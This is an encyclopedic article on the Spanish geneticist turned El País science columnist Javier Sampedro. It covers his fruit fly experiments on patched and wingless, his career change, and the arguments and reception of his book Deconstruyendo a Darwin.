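# Javier Sampedro: from fruit fly genetics to science columnist at El País

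## His career from the laboratory to the newspaper

Javier Sampedro Pleite (Madrid, 1960) is a Spanish molecular geneticist who became a science journalist. He researched fruit fly genetics in Madrid and Cambridge from 1983 to 1993, and has written for the Madrid daily El País since 1995. His first book, *Deconstruyendo a Darwin* (2002), is an essay on evolution in the light of modern genetics. Readers can easily confuse him with two other Spanish authors: a plant biologist of the same name who publishes on cell walls, and the economist and novelist José Luis Sampedro.

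*La globalización del periodismo científico bajo patrones anglosajones* (Cortiñas Rovira, 2007) set out the fullest chronology of Sampedro's life up to that date. Cortiñas Rovira, a journalism scholar at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, wrote his doctoral thesis on Sampedro's journalism and interviewed him 25 times for it, so much of the biography probably comes from Sampedro himself. It is well informed, but some details of the Cambridge years need correcting.

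### Genes, mutations and flies

His research, and much of what he later wrote for the public, depends on a few ideas from genetics. A gene is a stretch of DNA, the long molecule that parents pass to their offspring. The order of the four kinds of chemical unit along it is an instruction for making something the cell needs, usually a protein. To use a gene, the cell first copies it into a related molecule, RNA, and then assembles the protein by reading the copy three units at a time. Biologists call this expressing the gene. Nearly all the cells of an animal hold the same genes, and a muscle cell differs from a nerve cell because it expresses a different selection of them. The old problem of how an egg turns into an animal is therefore in large part about which cells switch on which genes, and when.

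A mutation is a change in DNA. Many mutations have no effect, but some stop a gene from working and others turn it on in cells where it should be inactive. Geneticists use both kinds to learn what genes do. If flies with a broken gene grow no wings, that gene must somehow help make wings. The gene *wingless* got its name this way, and fly genes tend to be named after what goes wrong without them. Geneticists can also do the reverse, forcing a gene on in every cell to see what changes. Sampedro's most prominently published paper, which appeared in *Nature* in 1991, reports such an experiment on a gene called *patched*.

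The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, suits this kind of work well. It produces a new generation in about ten days, a single female lays hundreds of eggs, and it has only four pairs of chromosomes, which makes it fairly easy to locate a mutation. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University began working with it around 1910, so geneticists in the 1980s could draw on some seventy years of catalogued mutants. The embryo develops outside the mother and hatches after about a day as a larva with a row of segments that are easy to count under a microscope.

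Two advances shortly before Sampedro began his doctorate made the fly even more attractive to researchers. In 1980 Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus published the results of a search for mutations that disrupt the segments of the embryo, which gave the field a list of genes to study, including *patched* and *wingless*. Two years later Gerald Rubin and Allan Spradling showed how to insert a chosen gene into the fly's DNA. Many of the fly's developmental genes also turned out to have close relatives in vertebrates, including humans, which made the work relevant well beyond insects.

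Natural selection, the subject of his first book, depends on mutations to supply new variants. The individuals in a population differ, and they inherit some of their differences. If an inherited variant helps its bearers survive and leave more descendants than the rest, it becomes more common with each generation. The advantage can be very small. In the simplest model, a variant that starts in 1% of individuals and gives its bearers 1% more offspring than the others will reach half the population in about 460 generations. Charles Darwin published the theory of natural selection in 1859, without knowing about genes or DNA.

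### Madrid, 1983 to 1990

Sampedro graduated in biology from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid in 1983, specialising in molecular biology. He stayed for a doctorate in Marta Izquierdo's laboratory, in the university's department of molecular biology, and completed it in 1988. According to Cortiñas Rovira, he then joined Ginés Morata's laboratory at the Centro de Biología Molecular Severo Ochoa as a postdoctoral researcher.

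Gras Pino's interview with Sampedro, *la ciència no es pot entendre si no es divulga*, from around 2004 in the University of Valencia's popular science magazine *Mètode*, gives a slightly different version. It places his doctorate at the Severo Ochoa centre and gives him seven years there. The two versions are compatible because the centre belongs jointly to the Universidad Autónoma and the CSIC, Spain's national research council. It is on the university's campus, and members of the university's molecular biology department run laboratories in it. Seven years from 1983 lead to 1990, just before he left for England, so they must include both the doctorate and his time under Morata. The author's note in Sampedro (2008), *Estimular la demanda*, an article on science communication, gives much the same outline, with the doctorate awarded by the university and his research done first at the Severo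 Ochoa and then in Cambridge.

Morata was by then well known in fly genetics. In 1973, with Antonio García-Bellido and Pedro Ripoll, he had shown that the fly's wing grows from separate groups of cells, which they called compartments, and that the descendants of one group do not cross into the next. Sampedro therefore trained among people who had been studying for fifteen years how cells in a growing animal are assigned their positions. The *Nature* paper, which he wrote with Isabel Guerrero, comes from this Madrid period, although it appeared in September 1991, after he had moved.

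In *Javier Sampedro*, an undated publisher's note from Herder, Morata calls Sampedro a brilliant scientist, finds it hard to imagine anyone in the Spanish media better prepared to explain biology, and adds that he is probably the only journalist in the world to have published an article in *Nature*. That last claim is very likely too strong, since other researchers with good publications have gone into journalism, and publishers print such praise to sell books. Morata's judgement of Sampedro's ability deserves more weight, because Sampedro worked in his laboratory for about two years and Morata could compare him with many other young scientists.

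### Cambridge, 1991 to 1993

In January 1991 Sampedro moved to the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, an institute of Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), and stayed until December 1993. Cortiñas Rovira calls it the "mecca" of modern biology and the workplace of Francis Crick, who discovered the double helix of DNA with James Watson. But Crick had left for the Salk Institute in California in the 1970s, so Sampedro could only have known his influence there secondhand.

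Cortiñas Rovira also mistakenly says that Peter Lawrence directed the whole laboratory. Lawrence was on its scientific staff from 1969 to 2006 and led a research group there, but the director during Sampedro's stay was Aaron Klug, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. The mistake matters a little because it makes Sampedro's position sound grander than it was. He was one postdoc in one fly group, in an institute where many other groups worked on quite different problems.

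Lawrence, who was born in 1941, wrote his 1966 thesis under the insect physiologist Vincent Wigglesworth on how hairs and bristles form on the milkweed bug. He later turned to *Drosophila*, and in 1992, in the middle of Sampedro's stay, he published *The Making of a Fly*, a short book on how genes build the animal. Morata had worked with Lawrence in Cambridge in the 1970s, and the two shared the Prince of Asturias Prize for scientific research in 2007. Lawrence's group was an obvious destination for a postdoc of Morata's who wanted to go abroad. By his own account, Sampedro also learned there to write about science so that an outsider could follow.

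It is less clear who paid for the three years. Cortiñas Rovira names a fellowship from the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), which sends young biologists to work in laboratories abroad. The main product of the Cambridge stay, a 1993 paper on *wingless*, instead acknowledges a Fleming Fellowship from the Spanish ministry. The most likely explanation is that he held both, one after the other, since EMBO's long-term fellowships ordinarily last no more than two years and he stayed for three.

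### Why he left research

At the end of 1993 Sampedro was 33 or about to be, with a doctorate, a paper in *Nature* and three years at one of the best institutions in his field. Many scientists with that record seek to lead their own research group. Sampedro instead returned to Madrid and in 1994 enrolled in the master's course in journalism that El País runs jointly with the Universidad Autónoma, where he had studied biology.

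When Gras Pino asked him about the move ten years later, he mostly cited his temperament. He said that ten years shut up in laboratories was a long time, and that liking the subject and being reasonably good at it were not enough. Scientists also had to be persevering, "or even stubborn", and he did not think he was. After so long on the same thing, he wanted a change from routine. Journalism also let him widen his view. He complained that science was a narrow profession, in which researchers seldom know what people in the laboratory next door are doing because it falls outside their own tiny area.

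Sampedro did not describe journalism as a vocation. It was not the first alternative he considered, and he ended up working in it full-time without having intended to. This is slightly at odds with Cortiñas Rovira's account, in which Sampedro travels to Cambridge to train as a researcher and returns three years later an excellent populariser. Cortiñas Rovira was arguing that British and American models had shaped Spanish science journalism, and a conversion in Cambridge suits that argument. Lawrence may well have formed Sampedro's prose, but nothing in Sampedro's own explanation suggests that he came home in December 1993 planning to write for newspapers.

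The shortage of secure research posts in Spain may have been another reason. He described it in the *Mètode* interview but did not apply it to himself. Spanish science, he said, was plainly underdeveloped until the start of the 1980s. Then the state put in money and copied the personnel policies of countries such as the United States, and many new PhDs left for elite laboratories abroad. The effort stalled in the 1990s, partly because of the economic crisis and partly for political reasons that he called complex. Scientists who had trained abroad could not return because Spain had no research posts for them or offered only precarious ones.

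The dates match his career closely. He graduated in 1983, as the expansion got under way, went abroad in 1991, and came back when the money had run out. Waiting for a permanent post in Madrid in 1994 would have taken great patience, and he doubted he had it. The shortage of posts probably made it easier to leave, but this is an inference and does not replace the reasons he gave. When Gras Pino asked him directly, he spoke of his character and of boredom, and he had no evident motive for hiding a shortage that he readily denounced a few minutes later.

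### El País, from 1995

Sampedro, who had a doctorate in molecular biology, joined El País as a staff writer in 1995. He worked first on economics, then on national news and on the local pages in Madrid and Seville, and moved to the society section in 1998. This gave him three years of ordinary reporting on subjects where his scientific training was no advantage, before he returned to science.

El País, like most Spanish newspapers, ran its science coverage in the society section, so that was the natural place for him. Sampedro has said that a discovery has to compete for space there with health, education, the environment, consumer affairs and religion, and gets in only if it is news. The section also included the paper's weekly supplements on science (*Futuro*, which dated from 1985) and health (*Salud*).

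From then on he wrote mainly about science. Cortiñas Rovira counted 532 signed pieces on scientific subjects between January 1998 and August 2003, or nearly two a week. Genetics was the most common theme, followed by evolution and the brain, with medicine close behind. The total includes a daily science column that he wrote in August 2002 and August 2003, which he collected in 2004 in his second book, *¿Con qué sueñan las moscas?* (What do flies dream of?).

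By 2008 he covered health, science and technology as a staff writer, and he has written for the paper ever since. An unofficial copy of his author page in the English edition, *javier sampedro*, lists news stories on the biochemist Juan Carlos Izpisúa's departure from a research centre in Barcelona, and pieces from the pandemic on new coronavirus variants. The entries from 2023 onwards are mostly essays and opinion pieces, on subjects including gene-edited crops in Africa, the books of Yuval Noah Harari and artificial intelligence.

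## The fruit fly experiments, 1991 to 1993

Between 1991 and 1993 Sampedro published two sets of experiments and a theoretical essay on how cells in different parts of one segment of the fly embryo develop differently. The differences are easiest to see on the belly of a newly hatched larva, where each segment has a belt of denticles, small hooks that help the larva grip as it crawls, followed by a stretch of smooth cuticle. Each segment is 11 or 12 cells long. According to *Wnt/Wingless Signaling in Drosophila* (Swarup and Verheyen, 2012), six rows of cells make denticles of varying size, shape and direction, and the rest make none. The cells have the same genes, so each must respond to some cue that depends on its position.

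Biologists call such cues positional information. Around 1970 Lewis Wolpert popularised the idea that many of them are morphogens, substances that spread from a source and become scarcer with distance. Cells near the source are exposed to a high concentration and switch on one set of genes, while cells further away are exposed to less and switch on another. The idea is attractive because a single substance could organise a whole row of cells, but it is hard to prove because a protein can form a gradient that cells don't use.

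The embryo sets up its segments in stages. In the first three hours, the pair-rule genes mark out the repeating units, and then many of these genes switch off. The segment polarity genes then organise the inside of each unit. Two of them, *wingless* and *engrailed*, are active in narrow, adjacent stripes, and the line between the stripes is the parasegment border. A parasegment is as long as a segment but sits slightly further forward, so it consists of the back of one visible segment and the front of the next. Cells do not mix across the border, much as in the wing compartments that Morata had helped to discover.

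Each stripe also maintains the other. Cells at the back of one parasegment release the protein Wingless, which keeps the gene *engrailed* on in the cells just behind them. Those cells release another protein, Hedgehog, which keeps the gene *wingless* on in the cells in front of them. Researchers had established by 1988 that the two stripes depend on each other, but Hedgehog's role was still a conjecture when Sampedro did his experiments.

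### Switching *patched* on everywhere

The Patched protein sits in the cell's outer membrane. Embryos that cannot make it lack the middle of every segment and have in its place a mirror-image copy of the remaining parts, including a second parasegment border. The *wingless* stripe spreads forwards, and an extra stripe of *engrailed* appears.

In a normal embryo, almost all cells express *patched* at first. The cells that express *engrailed* then turn *patched* off, and later those in the middle of the parasegment do too, which leaves two thin stripes of *patched* in each segment. Alicia Hidalgo and Philip Ingham had suggested in 1990 that this restriction mattered because *patched* had to be active in particular cells to keep *engrailed* off in front of the *wingless* stripe. If that was right, the stripes of *patched* were part of the positional information.

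Sampedro and Guerrero tested this in Madrid by removing the stripes. They joined *patched* to a heat-shock promoter, a piece of DNA that switches on the neighbouring gene in any cell when the animal is warm, and put the combination into flies. Warming the embryos then made cells everywhere express *patched*, including those that normally turn it off.

The embryos developed normally, but this alone was not decisive because they also had their own working copy of *patched*, expressed in its usual stripes. A stronger test used mutants whose own copy did not work, so the heat-shock version was their only source of the protein. The heat-shock version rescued these mutants. *Wingless* returned to its normal narrow stripe, the extra *engrailed* stripe did not appear, and the normal *engrailed* stripe was unaffected.

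If cells had been using the stripes of *patched* to determine their position, expressing the gene between the stripes as well should have disrupted the segment. Cells in some places need the gene, since the segment develops abnormally there without it. But the other cells can have it too and still develop correctly, so the presence or absence of Patched cannot be what makes the two groups different. Sampedro and Guerrero concluded that the gene's restricted expression does not itself allocate positional information, though their experiment could not show what does.

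A likely answer appeared in the same issue of *Nature*, on the pages just before theirs. Ingham, Taylor and Nakano (1991), in *Role of the Drosophila patched gene in positional signalling*, also found that *patched* was permissive rather than instructive, meaning that cells need it to respond properly but it does not determine which response they make. They proposed that Patched keeps *wingless* off in cells that would otherwise express it, and that Hedgehog, arriving from outside the cell, lifts this repression, so *wingless* stays on only where Hedgehog reaches. They suggested that Patched might itself be the receptor for Hedgehog, which would make it an unusual receptor that is active until the signal binds to it.

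Together the two papers account well for the rescued mutants. Patched can be present in every cell without disrupting the pattern, as long as Hedgehog is not present in every cell too. Only cells near the *engrailed* stripe receive Hedgehog, and of these, only the cells in front of the stripe are predisposed to express *wingless*, so *wingless* is expressed in a single narrow stripe.

### Wingless without stripes

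In Cambridge, Sampedro ran the same kind of test on *wingless*. This was a more ambitious target because embryos without *wingless* form no segments. They lose *engrailed* expression, and their cuticle has no proper pattern. Most researchers thought that the location of the Wingless protein was crucial. On one view, it was a signal from the cells that made it to their neighbours. On another, it was a morphogen, and cells used its concentration to detect their distance from the stripe of cells that made it.

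In *A role for wingless in the segmental gradient of Drosophila?* (1993), Sampedro, Johnston and Lawrence took embryos with no working *wingless* gene of their own and made cells all over the embryo produce the protein. Because Wingless was evenly distributed, neither its source nor its concentration could distinguish one cell from another. Under either prevailing view, the segments should have had no internal pattern.

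*Engrailed* remained active and confined to the front third of each parasegment, where it still marked the border. The cuticle pattern repeated from segment to segment, and on the animal's back the denticles were in their normal places and pointed the right way. The three researchers proposed that in the early embryo Wingless maintains and "seals" the parasegment borders, each of which keeps the gradient in one segment apart from the gradient in the next. They concluded that Wingless is neither a local instruction nor a morphogen at this stage, so the gradient would consist of some other substance.

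### Gradients held in by borders

Later the same year, Lawrence and Sampedro developed this proposal in an essay they described as speculative. The idea of a gradient repeated in every segment came from experiments on other insects twenty or thirty years earlier, some of them by Lawrence. In their version, the level of an unidentified morphogen determines what kind of cuticle a cell makes, and the direction of the gradient's slope determines which way the cell's denticles point. All segments have the same gradient, but they look different because the genes that give each segment its identity change how its cells respond.

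To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a parasegment is ten cells long and the morphogen level falls from 10 in the front cell to 1 in the back cell. Cells at 8 or above express *engrailed*, and cells at 2 or below express *wingless*. Cells with intermediate levels make denticles, and cells with levels closer to 10 or 1 make smooth cuticle. At each border, the back cell of one parasegment, at 1, sits next to the front cell of the next, at 10. Such a steep difference can last only if the border stops the morphogen from crossing.

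In the model, removing *wingless* makes the border leak, and the morphogen flows from the high side to the low side until every cell is at about 5 or 6. No cell reaches 8, so *engrailed* turns off. None is near either end of the range, so smooth cuticle disappears and denticles cover the belly, as they do in real *wingless* mutants. The slope that gave the denticles their direction also nearly disappears. Removing *engrailed* would flatten the gradient too, because the model needs both genes to maintain the border. This was Lawrence and Sampedro's explanation of why the two stripes depend on each other, and it didn't require a message to pass between them.

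A smaller leak leaves a wavy line with lower peaks and shallower valleys. Some cells can still express *engrailed*, but no valley is deep enough for cells to express *wingless*. The line now slopes down from each peak in both directions, which explains the symmetrical denticle belts of the weaker mutants.

Other mutants have too many borders. In embryos without the gene *naked*, an extra border forms in the middle of each parasegment, facing the opposite way. The morphogen level there drops straight from high to low, leaving no cells in the middle of the range, so the denticle belts vanish. One patch of fine denticles, known as the beard, survives in the first segment of the thorax, with some of its denticles reversed, and the model accounts for both facts. Lawrence and Sampedro also put *patched* in this group, attributing the mirror-image segments that Sampedro had rescued in Madrid to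 an extra border. They pointed out that embryos lacking both *patched* and *hedgehog* are less abnormal than embryos lacking either one, as expected if the first mutation adds borders and the second weakens them.

The essay also criticized how the field worked. Most models of the time gave each row of cells its own combination of active genes, and researchers adjusted them to fit each new result. Lawrence and Sampedro called this "carpentry", a word they took from Francis Crick's memoir. They wrote that such models fit the data but can be circular and can hide a simpler principle. They were also wary of epistasis, the method of combining two mutations to work out which gene acts first. The method is safe when genes act one after another, but they thought it precarious when the gene products might be parts of one structure, in a sheet of cells that are moving and dividing, and over hours in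 which the genes' functions change.

Their own model was open to a similar criticism. It explained many mutants with one curve, but nobody knew what the morphogen was, and the thresholds could differ from segment to segment. Because the model could be adjusted so freely, a good fit to known mutants is fairly weak evidence for it. They admitted that not having identified the molecule was a disadvantage and suggested ways to look for it. They also proposed injecting dye into cells to see whether it stopped at the parasegment border, as it did at compartment borders in other insects.

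### What lasted

The work on *patched* has lasted best. In *Regulation of wingless transcription in the Drosophila embryo* (1993), Ingham and Hidalgo found further evidence that *patched* and *hedgehog* belong to one signalling pathway that controls *wingless*. Biologists now accept the suggestion that Patched is Hedgehog's receptor. *Posterior Hox gene reduction in an arthropod* presents this as the standard account of the fly and reports signs of the same system in a mite. In this account Hedgehog supplies the positional cue, which explains why Sampedro and Guerrero could express *patched* everywhere without harm.

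The idea that Wingless acts as a seal did worse. Part of the case for it was that Wingless causes cells to accumulate Armadillo, a protein that helps to hold neighbouring cells together. But when Wingless binds to a cell, Armadillo also enters the nucleus and helps to switch genes on. According to Swarup and Verheyen, geneticists had by 1994 used epistasis to work out the basic sequence from Wingless through Armadillo to *engrailed*. The essay had distrusted epistasis, but Lawrence and Sampedro had accepted it for linear sequences, and this one turned out to be fairly linear.

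Lawrence reopened the morphogen question in 1996 with other colleagues, who saw a gap in the 1993 reasoning. The embryos in that experiment lacked *wingless* but still had *engrailed*, which pair-rule genes switch on in stripes before Wingless is needed. Those early stripes could have made cells release Hedgehog, or something else, in stripes too. A uniform supply of Wingless might then have produced an uneven pattern even if Wingless was a morphogen.

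So they removed both genes. The resulting embryos were short, almost round and unsegmented, with a lawn of denticles pointing in no particular direction. They introduced into these embryos an evenly distributed form of Wingless that works fully at 17°C and not at all at 28.5°C, and varied the temperature one degree at a time. In the first segment of the thorax, the cuticle changed in steps. With no active Wingless, it had the denticles normally found towards the front. At 23 to 24°C, it was smooth, like the middle of the normal segment. At 17°C, it grew the fine denticles of the beard, which normally lie further back, close to the source of Wingless.

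Three amounts of Wingless had produced three kinds of cuticle, in the same order as in the animal. When the team supplied Wingless in stripes instead, it affected cells a few rows away, and nearby denticles tended to point towards the source. The team judged that the earlier arguments against a morphogen, including Sampedro's, fell short of proof. They also acknowledged that the effect at a distance might not be direct and that Wingless alone accounted for only part of the segment.

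The 1996 experiment is good evidence that embryonic cells can respond to different amounts of Wingless, but weaker evidence that a normal embryo relies on those differences. Alexandre, Baena-Lopez and Vincent (2014) tested this more directly in *Patterning and growth control by membrane-tethered Wingless*. They stopped the protein from spreading by replacing the fly's *wingless* gene with one whose protein stays attached to the cell that makes it. The flies grew into adults with nearly normal bodies and slightly undersized wings.

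Morata wrote that any expert would have predicted that such a fly would not develop, in a passage a reader quoted in a comment on *In time of revision*, a blog post about the result (Martinez Arias, 2013). Martinez Arias had long doubted that Wingless was a morphogen in the wing, and thought the field had accepted the idea on thin evidence. Lawrence recalled in the discussion an experiment he had published with Vincent in 1994, in which Wingless seemed to keep *engrailed* switched on only in the adjacent cell.

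The tethered flies were not healthy, however. Stewart, Ramakrishnan and Cadigan (2019), in *Diffusion and function of Wnt ligands*, note that they are sterile and develop late, and that later work found serious defects in the gut and other defects in the renal tubules and the visual system. *Extracellular spreading of Wingless is required for Drosophila oogenesis* reports defects in the ovary too. In tissues that look normal, the tethered protein's longer life may compensate for its failure to spread. *Robust Wnt signaling is maintained by a Wg protein gradient* reports that it lasts longer than the ordinary protein in the wing. Hingole, Verma and Chaudhary (2025), in *Frizzled1 and Frizzled2 are not redundant for competitive survival under low-Wingless levels*, found that wing cells far from the source, where Wingless is scarce, need one particular receptor for it to survive. The gradient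 therefore seems to have some effect in the wing, even though the wing's pattern does not depend on it.

The question is still open for the skin of the embryo, the tissue Sampedro studied. Swarup and Verheyen accept that Wingless forms a gradient there, reaching about four cells forward, and that it makes cells produce smooth cuticle. But they found no evidence that different concentrations switch on different genes. They cite the 1993 rescue and a later experiment, in which tethered Wingless had its normal range in the embryo, as signs that the gradient is unnecessary. They think Wingless may stabilise a pattern that other mechanisms have already laid down. Sampedro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the protein's distribution, though in the modern account Wingless acts by sending a signal rather than by sealing a border.

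## Deconstruyendo a Darwin and its argument about evolution

Crítica published *Deconstruyendo a Darwin* in its Drakontos popular science series in September 2002, four years after Sampedro began covering science for El País. The subtitle translates as "the enigmas of evolution in the light of the new genetics", and Ginés Morata, Sampedro's former supervisor, wrote the prologue. Sampedro argues that natural selection explains how living things become finely adapted to their surroundings, but that some of the largest changes in the history of life may also have needed other mechanisms.

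Sampedro accepts evolution, and his argument gives no support to creationism or intelligent design. Reviewing *Deconstruyendo a Darwin* for the Spanish sceptics' magazine El Escéptico, Félix Ares de Blas stresses that all the mechanisms Sampedro proposes are natural. According to a 2010 review in the Mexican journal Ciencias, Sampedro thinks Darwin had the best idea in history, one that removed any need for gods or designers. He also thinks the idea is imperfect, because Darwin tackled the problem of origins before anyone knew the laws of genetics or the structure of the cell.

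Sampedro mainly argues against gradualism, the view that large evolutionary changes are the sum of many small ones. Darwin held this view, and in the 1940s biologists made it part of the modern synthesis, which combined natural selection with genetics. A biologist can reject gradualism in a particular case and still accept natural selection, since selection can act on variants of any size. Much of the disagreement over the book is about whether such a biologist is still a Darwinian.

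Sampedro told Cortiñas Rovira that he had read almost everything by Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist who argued that species change in short bursts between long periods of stability. He also called Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) magnificent, although Dennett attacks Gould at length in it.

### The merger that made the modern cell

Animals, plants and fungi have eukaryotic cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus. Most of these cells also contain mitochondria, which release energy from food, and plant cells have chloroplasts, which capture light. Bacteria have none of these structures. From 1967 the American biologist Lynn Margulis argued that the eukaryotic cell arose when different bacteria began living one inside another. Sampedro adopted her account. In the version that Ares summarises, one bacterium gave rise to the nucleus, another to the mitochondria and another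 to the chloroplasts.

The genetic evidence that mitochondria and chloroplasts descend from bacteria is very strong. Both still carry some DNA of their own, and its sequence places mitochondria within one group of bacteria and chloroplasts within another. Sampedro inferred that this evolutionary step came from a lucky union of whole organisms rather than a slow build-up of one-letter mutations.

He was right about that, and it is the best case in the book. A cell that takes in a bacterium can gain thousands of genes at once. Ares replied, also correctly, that the union only supplied a new variant and that natural selection then determined whether it lasted. Much of what followed was gradual. Over more than a billion years, the host's descendants lost most of the bacterium's genes or moved them to the nucleus, so a human mitochondrion now has only 37 genes.

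Later research has strengthened the case for a merger. In 2015 biologists described DNA from Arctic seabed microbes that belong to the archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. These microbes have genes for proteins previously known only in eukaryotes, and they are the closest living relatives of the cell that took in the ancestor of mitochondria. Nobody has found comparable evidence for the claim that the nucleus was once a bacterium, and many biologists think the host cell formed it from its own membranes.

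### Hox genes and the origin of animals

The case closest to Sampedro's own research starts with fruit flies in which a mutation has given one part of the body the form of another. A normal fruit fly has one pair of wings and, behind them, a pair of small balancing organs called halteres. In 1915 Calvin Bridges, of Morgan's group at Columbia, found a mutant with a second pair of wings in place of the halteres. Another mutant, *Antennapedia*, has legs in place of antennae.

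Geneticists traced such mutants to eight genes, now called Hox genes, which lie in two groups on the fly's third chromosome. Each contains a very similar stretch of about 180 DNA units. Since cells read a gene three units at a time, this stretch specifies 60 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. That part of the protein attaches to DNA near other genes and switches them on or off. A Hox gene therefore controls the genes that build a leg or a wing, according to where the cell lies between head and tail.

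Then researchers found Hox genes in other animals. In the mouse, 59 of the 60 amino acids are the same as in the fly, although the two lineages separated more than 500 million years ago. Their common ancestor had one set of Hox genes, but the mouse has four because the whole set doubled twice. Four full sets of 13 would make 52 genes, but the mouse has only 39 left.

From this evidence Sampedro inferred that evolution is modular. Ares describes evolution as lazy because it reuses a whole genetic mechanism once it has one that works. The module here is the Hox genes, their proteins and the genes that those proteins control. Evolution can copy this module, alter the copy slightly and use it to make another structure. A new body part then does not require hundreds of separate mutations, because most of the machinery already exists and works together.

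Earlier critics of gradualism, such as William Bateson in 1894 and Richard Goldschmidt in 1940, had gone further and thought that new types of animal could arise in one jump, from mutants as strange as these. The usual objection is that a large random change to a working body nearly always makes it worse, and the four-winged fly does fly poorly. This objection mostly doesn't apply to modular evolution, because a spare copy of a gene can change while the original keeps doing its job.

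But Ares pointed out that biologists already regarded gene duplication as an ordinary part of Darwinian evolution. The different human haemoglobins, for instance, come from copies of one ancestral gene. Antonio Fontdevila, a fly geneticist at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, gave a fuller gradualist reply to the Hox argument in a lecture printed in 2007 in *eVOLUCIÓN*, the journal of the Spanish Society for Evolutionary Biology (SESBE). He saw the shared genes as evidence that animals descend from a common ancestor, as Darwin held. They did refute a claim by Ernst Mayr, a prominent gradualist, that looking for matching genes in distantly related organisms was useless. Mayr had underestimated how long genes last, but that error has no bearing on the size of evolutionary steps.

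Fontdevila then explains how animals with the same genes can look different. Next to each gene lie short sequences, 6 to 20 units long, where regulatory proteins attach, and the combination of proteins determines where in the body the gene is active. If an animal has 500 such proteins, there are 250,000 possible ordered pairs and 125 million triples (Fontdevila gives 12.5 million, a tenth of the correct figure). A small mutation can add or remove one attachment site, changing what a gene does in one part of the body without affecting its other uses. Selection can therefore reshape an animal in small steps without changing the Hox proteins.

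Later research mostly supports Fontdevila here. The module is less of a unit than Sampedro's argument requires. Sponges have no Hox genes, and in the octopus they are scattered across the genome. The genes they control also vary. *Ubx*, the Hox gene that gives a fly halteres, is active in a butterfly's hindwings too, but there it controls a different set of genes and the wings are full-sized.

Some evolutionary steps have nevertheless been larger than a strict gradualist would expect. Several freshwater populations of the stickleback, a small fish, have lost their pelvic spines since the last ice age. In 2010 geneticists traced the loss to deletions of a single genetic switch beside the gene *Pitx1*. One mutation can therefore remove most of a structure and still spread by natural selection. Building a new structure is harder, and the stickleback is not an example of it.

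### Sudden appearances in the fossil record

Morata wrote in the prologue that Sampedro had brought together the Hox genes and the Cambrian explosion, the period in which most of the main animal body plans first appear as fossils. Fontdevila says it began 544 million years ago and lasted less than forty million years. Critics of gradualism think this is too short a time for these body plans to have evolved through an accumulation of small changes.

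Forty million years is short by geological standards, but it is long enough for a change that looks sudden in the fossil record to have happened in many small steps. If each variant with a 1% advantage takes 460 generations to spread, as in the earlier example, an animal that breeds once a year could go through about 87,000 such changes one after another in that time, and in reality many variants spread at once. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells would take about 364,000 generations to become an eye with a lens if every step altered some part by only 1%. They based this estimate on assumptions meant to be pessimistic.

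The fossil record also makes the process appear to start later than it did, since soft-bodied animals rarely fossilize. Fontdevila cites studies that compared the DNA of living animals and concluded that some of the main groups separated more than a billion years ago. Later estimates give more recent dates. One from 2011 puts the common ancestor of all animals at around 800 million years ago and the first splits within many of the main groups in the 100 million years before the Cambrian. That still leaves plenty of time for gradual change. The explosion needs an explanation, perhaps rising oxygen or the arrival of predators, but its speed alone does not refute gradualism.

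### One code for all life

The strangest case in the book is the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate DNA into protein. There are an enormous number of ways to match the 64 possible groups of three DNA units to the 20 standard amino acids, yet all known organisms use the same code, apart from small variations. Ares knew of 19 such variants, including the one in mitochondria.

Sampedro took his explanation of why all life shares one genetic code from Francis Crick. If life arose on Earth, several codes might have evolved. The usual explanation for why only one remains is that the organisms using it were so successful that they eliminated the rest, but one would expect a few of the others to survive in some remote niche, and none has been found. Crick therefore suggested that life came from elsewhere, a hypothesis known as panspermia. Many codes might exist where life began, but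 only one reached Earth.

Ares had always considered panspermia idiotic, because it just moves the origin of life to another place. He conceded that this was the first coherent argument for it he had read, but said it was not necessarily true.

The argument is weak because a single genetic code shows only that all living things have a common ancestor, which could have lived on Earth as easily as anywhere else. Whole lineages often die out, and four billion years is long enough for all those with other codes to have disappeared. Research has also helped explain this loss. Microbes often exchange genes, and a gene is of little use to a cell with a different code, so early organisms that shared a code would have had an advantage. The code also does not look random. Similar groups of DNA units tend to specify chemically similar amino acids, and selection may have favoured this arrangement because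 it limits the damage from mistakes.

Samples that a NASA spacecraft brought back from the asteroid Bennu in 2023 contained 14 of the 20 amino acids that life uses to make proteins, and all five bases found in DNA and RNA. Space may therefore have supplied some of the ingredients of life, which is a much smaller claim than Crick's.

### Language and the Baldwin effect

For the origin of language, Sampedro turned to the Baldwin effect. Ares credits it to a 1902 work by the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, but Baldwin had already described it in 1896. The effect explains how behaviour that animals first have to learn can become partly innate, without anything they learn entering their DNA. If some early humans began to talk and left more children than the others, any inherited variant that made speech easier to learn would spread, and after many generations children would be born with some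 of what their ancestors had to learn. Ares reports that, on this view, the brain structures for language could advance very quickly.

A computer simulation that Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published in 1987 shows why learning might help. They imagined a brain with 20 connections that is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Each connection has two settings, so a random set of genes has about one chance in a million of getting them all right, and near misses give no advantage. But an individual that inherits ten correct settings and can experiment with the other ten has only 1,024 combinations to try, and will probably succeed within the thousand attempts the simulation allows. One with eleven correct settings will usually succeed sooner and have more offspring, so selection can favour each small improvement.

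The Baldwin effect is therefore a poor argument against gradualism. It explains an apparent leap as a series of small steps, each driven by natural selection. Ares himself made the point about selection, writing that the effect, if it exists, is clearly Darwinian.

The genetic evidence for this case was weak in 2002 and is not much stronger now. In 2001 researchers linked a gene, *FOXP2*, to an inherited speech disorder in a British family. The next year another group estimated that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years, which would have fit a rapid origin of language. But Neanderthals turned out to have the same version of the protein, and in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no sign of recent selection on the gene in a more varied sample of human genomes.

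### How reviewers and biologists responded

Ares admired the writing and the references, and recommended the book, though he called some of its ideas rather strange. He mainly objected that Sampedro portrayed evolutionary biologists as accepting only gradual change and one-letter mutations. Ares, who is not a geneticist, had always supposed that duplicated genes, genes carried by viruses and lucky mergers of bacteria were all part of Darwinism.

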